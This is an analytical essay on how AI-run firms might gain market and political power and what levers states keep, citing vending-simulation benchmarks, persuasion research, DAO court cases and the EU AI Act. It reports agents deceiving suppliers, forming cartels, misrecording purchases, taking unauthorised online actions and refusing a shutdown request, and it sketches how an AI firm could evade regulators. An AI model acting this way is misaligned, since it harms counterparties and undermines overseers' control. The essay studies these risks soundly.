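AI agents have made much larger profits in simulations. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether a model could run a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each task was simple, but the models often performed worse as the test went on. Backlund and Petersson wrote that the abilities to acquire capital and manage resources have "dual-use potential", because people could use them for good or ill.

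The current version gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, the best result so far. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

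Newer models do not always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, while the older Claude Opus 5 had made $11,182. All three models in that test deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

Simulations in which models compete for the same customers give some idea of how those models might behave in a market they could dominate. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. Blockworks describes another model that paid its competitors to leave and raised its prices once they had gone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented rival bids from suppliers and broke agreements with other agents.

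Paying rivals to leave is close to the fourth step in the table, since customers with no other supplier depend on the one that remains. But simulated customers cannot complain to a newspaper, sue or go to another shop. The models also had instructions to make as much money as possible, so their tactics may be better evidence of how they pursue an assigned goal than of what they would do otherwise.

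Researchers have since built many similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of an online store, a cross-border shop, a supermarket and a group of four online stores that share a warehouse. These simulations will make models easier to compare, but a high score is still poor evidence of real earning power. By the time Andon Labs opened its shop in San Francisco, it had found vending machines too easy for its models, but the shop lost $40,000 in five months.

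### Keeping the money and using it

To gain power through markets, an AI-run business needs assets that its human owners will not take back. The real AI-run shops have no such assets. Luna can spend its budget, but Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the staff and could cancel its card. Whether an AI system could hold property more securely depends on the legal arrangements discussed earlier, such as a company without members.

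The evidence that AI agents can turn money into further capacity is somewhat better. Luna found painters online, gave them instructions by telephone and paid them. It also applied for a loan, according to Bzh.life. An AI-run business that could borrow against its own earnings could grow without relying on its founders' money. But Luna's shop loses money every month, so a bank is unlikely to lend to it on that basis.

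None of these businesses has made its customers dependent on it. Andon Market sells candles, books and games that people can easily buy elsewhere. The shop depends on its human staff much more than they depend on Luna. The clerk sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. An AI system that ran payments or hospital software would be harder to ignore, but nobody has tested an AI-run firm in that position.

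Petersson expects this to change quickly. He told Fortune that AI agents could already run a vending machine business, and that they might be able to run a company like Walmart in two years and health care in five. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, and Fortune's test gives some reason to doubt it. About 25 of its journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

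### Persuasion and unauthorised action

An AI system might also gain influence without running a business, by persuading people who already have power. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result matters more, because people who say they have changed their minds may not act on it.

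Persuading someone to donate is much easier than changing a law. One person can decide to donate, while a law usually needs the agreement of ministers, legislators and officials, who also hear from opponents that could use equally persuasive AI systems. An AI-run firm that also had money to spend on politics would probably have more influence than one that relied on persuasion alone.

AI systems may also gain resources or access without permission. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported 19 actions on the internet that the testers had not authorised, in 10 of 122 test runs. None of the 19 actions shows a lasting accumulation of wealth or authority.

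The rate in AISI's report depends on the tasks and permissions the testers chose, so we cannot infer from it how often AI systems would do such things in ordinary use. But it weakens one assumption behind the five steps, that an AI system would gain power only by means its owners had approved. An AI-run firm that almost always kept to its contracts could still do something unauthorised fairly often if it took thousands of actions a day.

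An AI system would show lasting power if, for example, it kept control of an account after its owners had tried to recover it, and went on using the money to pay for computing power. Vendo's behaviour in the Fortune test is much weaker evidence. When a journalist asked it to shut itself down and return control to a human, it refused. But it had also rejected a forged letter that claimed official approval for another request, and it may have been right to ignore an order from someone with no authority over it.

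### How fast could a firm grow without a sovereign grant?

Companies led by people can grow very fast without a sovereign grant. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects its recent revenue over a full year, reportedly rose from about $1 billion in early 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. No state gave Anthropic a monopoly or the right to govern anyone. Its $200 million Pentagon contract was worth less than 0.5% of a year's revenue at the May 2026 rate.

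An AI-run firm with revenue of $1 million a year would have to grow 47,000-fold to reach $47 billion. If its revenue grows by a factor of *g* every year, this takes ln(47,000) ÷ ln(*g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Anthropic's revenue grew 47-fold in about 16 months, or roughly 18-fold a year. The table compares that rate with doubling every year.

| | Doubling every year | Growing 18-fold every year |
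|---|---|---|
| Revenue after one year | $2 million | $18 million |
| Revenue after two years | $4 million | $324 million |
| Revenue after three years | $8 million | $5.8 billion |
| Time to reach $47 billion | 15.5 years | 3.7 years |

The example assumes that the growth rate never falls, although growth usually slows as a firm gets bigger. It also assumes that the firm can always find customers, computing power and money to expand, and that no rival or government hinders it. Anthropic, which raised billions of dollars from investors to pay for its growth, has grown at close to the fastest rate of any large company. There is no evidence from AI-run shops that they could grow that fast.

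At the slower rate, a government would have plenty of warning. The firm would take ten years to reach $1 billion and more than five years after that to reach $47 billion. At the faster rate, it would be a medium-sized business after two years and a very large one before the end of the fourth. The federal case against Standard Oil took longer than that, about five years from suit to break-up. However, revenue only measures sales. A firm with $47 billion in sales may make no profit, and its customers may be able to leave whenever they like.

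### Could people lose influence through ordinary competition?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

1. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI systems become better and cheaper at this work, companies and governments will need people less.
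3. Competition will push them to make the change, because those that keep people in charge will fall behind.
4. People will then have less bargaining power, and voting and consumer choice may not be enough to make up for it.
5. Losses in one area will make others harder to prevent, for instance when AI-generated wealth buys political influence.

They conclude that people might never get this influence back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of dangers from AI, also lists concentration of power and growing dependence on AI among the risks that can arise without any single system behaving badly.

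On this account, the freight and payments firm could gain power without deceiving or threatening anyone. Each hospital would have a good reason to switch to the firm, because keeping its own payments department would cost more. The danger would come from all of them switching. An AI system would then be in charge of the country's payments without any official having decided to put it there, and there might be no point at which anyone clearly should have objected.

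Parliament controlled the East India Company partly through the British people the company needed to run it, which supports the first premise. But the third premise is open to doubt, because governments can set limits that apply to every competitor. Factories that employed young children had lower costs than those that did not, but in 1833 Parliament restricted child labour across a whole industry at once. Such limits are harder to set when the competitors are in different countries. New Jersey's welcome for Standard Oil showed the same difficulty between states within the United States.

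Another objection is that people would still own the AI-run firms and could tell them what to do. If millions of people held shares, the profits from AI might even make them more independent than their jobs do now. But ownership protects only owners, and they would still rely on courts and police to enforce their rights. If the state no longer needed most people's work or taxes, it might have less reason to protect them.

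Economic theory gives some grounds for hope even if an AI system doesn't care about people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines an AI system that is far more capable than any human and wants zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people can punish it, for example by limiting its electricity. It would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather buy than be punished, so it buys whenever it expects people to punish theft.

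The threat works only if punishing the system costs people less than putting up with the theft. Suppose a theft would cost them $10 million and cutting the system's electricity would cost $4 million. They would cut the electricity, and since the system can predict this, it buys instead of stealing. But if hospitals relied on the same system, cutting its electricity might cost $50 million. People would be better off accepting the loss, so the system could steal without being punished. Dependence, the fourth step in the table, can therefore weaken a government's threats long before anyone tests them.

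Thompson also argues that people could avoid catastrophe even if they could not punish the system. If several such systems competed and people could move between them, each would have a reason not to take so much that people left. If one system ruled everyone, it would still gain by letting people keep enough to go on producing, as long as it cared about its future income. If it had no long-term interest in people, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on, so it would have to pay in advance for what it wanted.

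Thompson is replying to predictions that a powerful AI system would destroy humanity, not to *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the two arguments are largely compatible. Thompson accepts that people become worse off in each successive case. In the second, they survive under an AI ruler that takes part of what they produce because that is in its own interest, but they no longer have the political influence that Kulveit and Douglas fear losing. Trade is also the good outcome in Thompson's model, whereas the freight and payments firm would gain its power entirely by trading.

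## What could a state withdraw if there were no charter?

A government could still cut an AI-run entity off from its bank, computers or customers, because the entity depends on other people for all of these. But the government would usually need evidence that the entity had broken a rule, and those people might be in countries whose governments did not want to help.

### What an AI-run entity needs from others

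The table lists what a business like the freight and payments firm would depend on. Legal grounds vary between countries, so the table gives common ones.

| What it needs | Who controls it | Usual legal grounds for cutting it off | Could it go abroad or do without? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Company registries and courts | Misconduct, or failure to file accounts | It can usually register elsewhere within weeks |
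| Licences | Regulators of payments, transport and so on | Breach of the licence's conditions | Foreign licences seldom count, but a licensed partner might do the regulated work |
| Enforceable title and contracts | Courts and legislatures | A freezing or confiscation order, or a law that makes certain contracts void | It can choose foreign law for contracts, but not for land or machinery |
| Bank and payment access | Banks and payment networks | Sanctions, money-laundering rules or a court order | Foreign banks may accept it; cryptocurrency covers some payments |
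| Computing capacity | Owners of data centres and makers of chips | Sanctions, export controls or a court order | It can move to any country with enough chips, but cannot do without |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Unpaid bills, danger or an emergency | It can generate its own or move, but cannot do without |
| Permission to sell | Market regulators and customs officers | Safety, competition or AI law | It can sell elsewhere, but loses those customers |

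The AI systems themselves need only computing and electricity to run. As Arbel and colleagues write, "An AI with no compute cannot even run." They add that a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world, so a government that seized one data centre might not stop a firm that rented space in several. But a large model needs many expensive chips, and few companies make them. A national freight network's AI systems would probably also need buildings with a large power supply, which are much harder to hide than a bitcoin key on a memory stick.

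In many countries, electricity utilities must serve any customer who pays, so a government that wanted to cut off power to a law-abiding data centre would normally need a new law or a real emergency.

A bank or cloud-computing company can usually end a contract by giving notice, without proving that the customer did anything wrong, so a government may be tempted to press the supplier instead of going to court. American law sets some limits on this. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a former New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it because of its political views.

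### Ooki DAO: a judgment against an absent defendant

American courts have already dealt with businesses that had no ordinary company behind them. People made the decisions in all of those businesses, but a government facing an unregistered AI-run entity would have many of the same problems.

From 2019 an American company called bZeroX ran a service on the Ethereum blockchain that let customers bet on the prices of virtual currencies with borrowed money. It consisted of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone uses them. In August 2021 bZeroX handed control of the service to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, alleged that the founders expected this change to prevent it from taking action against them.

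The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 but could find nobody to accept the legal papers. According to *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, a commentary by the law firm Kramer Levin, the court let the agency deliver them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and an online discussion forum. Nobody appeared in court on the DAO's behalf.

The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) therefore accepted the CFTC's allegations as true and held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which made it a "person" that the CFTC could sue. American courts had authority over it because token holders had voted from the United States and the founders had promoted it there. The judge imposed the maximum penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, $643,542 in total.

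The court could block the website more easily than the smart contracts used for trading. The Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) ordered the DAO, and any US web host or domain registrar that received notice of the order, to take the site down. The judge thought this might be the only way to make his ban on illegal trading effective. But as Kramer Levin notes, people with enough technical skill could still use the smart contracts directly.

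Collecting the penalty was also difficult. According to an unverified website, the DAO's treasury held more than $3 million, but Kramer Levin thought the people who held the keys were probably outside the United States and would not release the money voluntarily. The CFTC (2023) had more success with the founders, whom it could name. In a separate administrative order, it found them liable for the DAO's debts from these violations.

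The judge called the DAO's absence a "strategic decision". Kramer Levin doubts this, because anyone who appeared would have admitted to being a token holder and might have had to pay the whole judgment. Each holder therefore had a good reason to stay away, even if the holders had never discussed it. This explanation is more worrying for a government, because it implies that a leaderless organisation can avoid answering in court without planning to.

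Token holders controlled keys that could pause trading, change the software's code and move customers' money. If the CFTC had found enough of them, a court could have ordered them to stop the service. An AI-run entity might keep such keys to itself, and then no human investor could carry out that order, even if the court found them all.

Four outside organisations opposed the CFTC in written briefs, and their lawyers appeared at the hearing, but they argued almost entirely about how the law should classify DAOs. The DAO itself offered no defence, so the court entered a default judgment. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that the ruling has limited power as a precedent.

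### Lido DAO: suing the investors

Some of the defendants in the Lido DAO case did fight it. Lido pools customers' Ether, Ethereum's currency, and puts it up as the deposit required to earn rewards for checking transactions. Lido keeps 5 per cent of the rewards. Andrew Samuels, who lost money on about 132 Lido tokens, sued the DAO and four investment firms for failing to register the tokens as securities.

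In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Judge Chhabria (2024) ruled on whether the case could go ahead. A company called Dolphin argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was only software. Chhabria rejected this because Samuels had alleged that Lido held votes, kept a treasury and employed more than 70 people. Dolphin also argued that anyone could copy and run the program, but Chhabria answered that Samuels was suing the organisation behind one particular version, not the program itself.

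Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they did not mean to. Each partner can be liable for what the partnership does, which gave Samuels someone to pursue. One of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus, another lived in the Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown, but three of the four investment firms had allegedly taken or planned an active part in running the business. The judge kept those three in the case and dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures. He had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Lido was a partnership or whether anyone owed Samuels money.

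The ruling did not stop Lido's service, which by Samuels's account was handling more than $30 billion at a time. Samuels had brought a private claim for compensation and was not asking the court to take the software offline. But a government could use the same legal theory to find people with money and offices. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* notes that another federal court in California had already said token holders in Ooki DAO's predecessor could be partners.

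Both routes would be harder to use against an entity made up only of AI systems. California law defines partnerships and unincorporated associations as groups of two or more persons, and an AI system is not a legal person. A court could still look for the people who set up the entity or received its profits, but there may be none within reach.

### Tornado Cash: software that nobody can switch off

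Tornado Cash mixes many users' cryptocurrency together so outsiders cannot easily tell who paid whom. Its developers put it on Ethereum in 2019. In 2020 they gave up control of its main programs in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could change or remove at least twenty of its smart contracts.

Some users of Tornado Cash had lawful reasons for secrecy. One wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. But North Korean hackers also used it to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list. Americans could no longer deal with it without permission, and the Treasury claimed the power to block its property, including the smart contracts.

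The Treasury lost on appeal in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the relevant law let the government block only "property", which must be something people can own. He reasoned that nobody could own the unchangeable programs because nobody could stop others from using them. He added that the sanctions had not achieved their purpose, since the North Koreans were "not actually blocked from retrieving their assets". He left any change to the law to Congress.

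The sanctions could still have made Tornado Cash less useful. The more people pay into a pool, the harder it is to trace any one payment, so each honest user who left made the remaining payments easier to follow. A government may be able to weaken a service that depends on many users even if it cannot switch off the program.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The next month, after the Fifth Circuit had sent the case back, the trial court declared the original designation unlawful. Criminal cases against the developers continued separately. A Dutch court had sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering in May 2024, according to Unlock Blockchain. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking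 sanctions. Prosecutors could convict the people who built the software, but the convictions did not shut it down.

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning is narrow. Willett noted that developers can disconnect programs they still control. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, another law firm's commentary, notes that many DAOs keep some control over their services, so the ruling would probably not protect them. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires DAOs to use smart contracts they can upgrade or amend. A DAO that accepted this condition could bring its software back within the Treasury's power.

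An AI-run freight firm could not easily follow Tornado Cash's example. Thousands of computers around the world run Ethereum's simple programs as part of keeping the network going, but a large AI model would be far too expensive to run that way. The firm would also have to add ports, change prices and correct mistakes, and any AI system able to make those changes could also carry out a court's order to stop. The firm might put its savings in an unchangeable smart contract so that no court could seize them, but it would still have to pay for chips and electricity from companies that a court could find.

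### The European Commission's power over AI models

The European Union can restrict some AI providers' access to its market even though it has never granted them a charter. Its 2024 AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documents. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, though its provider can contest the label.

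The Commission can ask a provider for documents and test its model. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can tell the provider to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these instructions requests, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power to take a model off the market yet. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it may be some time before anyone knows how much of its power the Commission is willing to use.

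The rules apply to whoever supplies the model. If the freight and payments firm rented a model from an AI laboratory, the Commission could act against the laboratory, but a withdrawal would also affect the laboratory's other European customers. If the firm had trained the model itself and used it to serve European ports, it would probably count as a provider. Even then, the Commission would have to show a breach or a risk of the kind the Act covers. It would not be enough that European ports could not do without the firm, although competition law might apply if the firm abused its position.

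A foreign provider must normally appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission someone to contact. But the Commission cannot stop the provider from serving other countries. A recall also cannot reliably remove a model that people have already downloaded and can run on their own computers.

### One firm in four countries

Suppose an AI-run logistics firm is registered in Panama, keeps its money in Singapore, rents computers in Norway for $20 million a month and sells its services to ports in Brazil for $40 million a month. It has $60 million in the bank and $10 million in cryptocurrency. It could register elsewhere in two weeks, find a new bank in two months and move to new computers in three. This invented example shows why the order of events matters.

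Brazil decides that the firm has too much power over its ports and wants to reduce that power. The other three countries have less reason to act because Panama collects fees from the firm, Singapore's bank holds its deposits, and Norway sells it electricity.

If Panama alone dissolved the company, the firm would have time to register a new company elsewhere and transfer its contracts while the old one wound up its affairs, and port operations might continue without interruption.

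If Singapore alone froze the account, the firm could pay for half a month of computing with its cryptocurrency. To get through the next six weeks, it would need a new bank account or $30 million in credit. It could also ask the ports to pay the data centre directly, since they owe the firm twice what the computing costs. The freeze would be expensive, but the firm would probably survive.

Norway could do the most damage alone. If a Norwegian data centre dropped the firm, the firm could copy its software to another country within hours, but it would need three months to find enough chips. Brazil's ports would have to manage without it during that time, and some might not return as customers. However, a Norwegian court would need a reason to make a data centre drop a customer that paid its bills and broke no Norwegian law.

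Brazil could ban the firm from selling there, but its own ports would stop working if they had no replacement. A Brazilian court could instead order the ports to pay the $40 million a month into a court account, if it found legal grounds. The firm's reserves would cover its computing costs for three and a half months, which might give the ports time to hire staff or another supplier. But the firm could stop work on the first day. Brazil would be in a much better position if the ports had kept enough staff to run a basic service.

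The four countries would achieve far more by acting on the same day than by taking the same measures one after another. If they acted together, the firm would have trouble replacing anything, because a new bank would require proof of registration, a new data centre would require payment, and the firm could not earn money without computers. If they acted three months apart, the firm could repair each loss before the next.

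Each government would also need its own legal ground to act. Courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties, and countries often help with a foreign investigation only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law. Fraud by the firm might give all four governments grounds to act, but if the firm had only become too important to Brazil's ports, the other three would probably have none.

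Governments can act together quickly when they agree on a threat. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Commission and several European governments announced that they would cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments. But they were responding to a war, and the governments of Norway and Singapore would be unlikely to act as urgently over a dispute about port fees in Brazil.

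A country outside the group could also let the firm move there. LoPucki treats the mobility of algorithms, of assets and operations, and of legal entities as separate problems. In this case, the firm could send its software to a fifth country in hours and register there within weeks, but moving its computing would take months. It would still have lost Brazil's ports, so Brazil would have ended its dependence on the firm even though the firm had survived.

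### Compared with Parliament and the East India Company

Parliament controlled most of what the East India Company needed from Britain, and could change it by passing its own laws. In the logistics example, four legislatures would each need to pass an Act or already have suitable laws, and three of them would be acting for another country's benefit.

Some governments are closer to Parliament's position than Brazil would be. The United States has a large market, many of the main cloud-computing and chip-design companies, and influence over banks that deal in dollars, so it could put pressure on an AI-run firm registered almost anywhere. The Ooki judgment shows that American courts may treat votes and advertising from inside the country as enough to give them jurisdiction. The EU can also close a large market, although it has less control over the supply of chips. A small country that depended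 on a foreign firm would need help from one of these powers, and that power might prefer to keep the firm under its own influence.

Of the three advantages that a grant may give a state, general law best provides a legal ground. The CFTC relied on a registration rule, and the European Commission can rely on the AI Act, without either needing to have granted the business its power. But both have to show some breach or risk, whereas under the charter of 1600 the Crown did not have to show that the Company had done anything wrong.

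Courts can also name a defendant when no charter has done so, as they did with Ooki DAO. But officials can win a judgment against an entity without learning who holds the keys that control it. Rules that require a foreign provider to appoint a representative, or a bank to check who its customers are, help more because they apply before a dispute begins. An unregistered AI-run entity that used only cryptocurrency could avoid many of these checks, but it would struggle to sell to a port or a hospital.

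General law rarely sets an expiry date. Some licences need renewal, and so do many contracts for computing and electricity, but suppliers decide whether to renew those contracts and usually want the business. The AI Act sets no date on which a provider must ask permission to stay in the European market. Unless a licence runs out, a government has to decide when to act, and it may wait until the ports can no longer operate without the firm.
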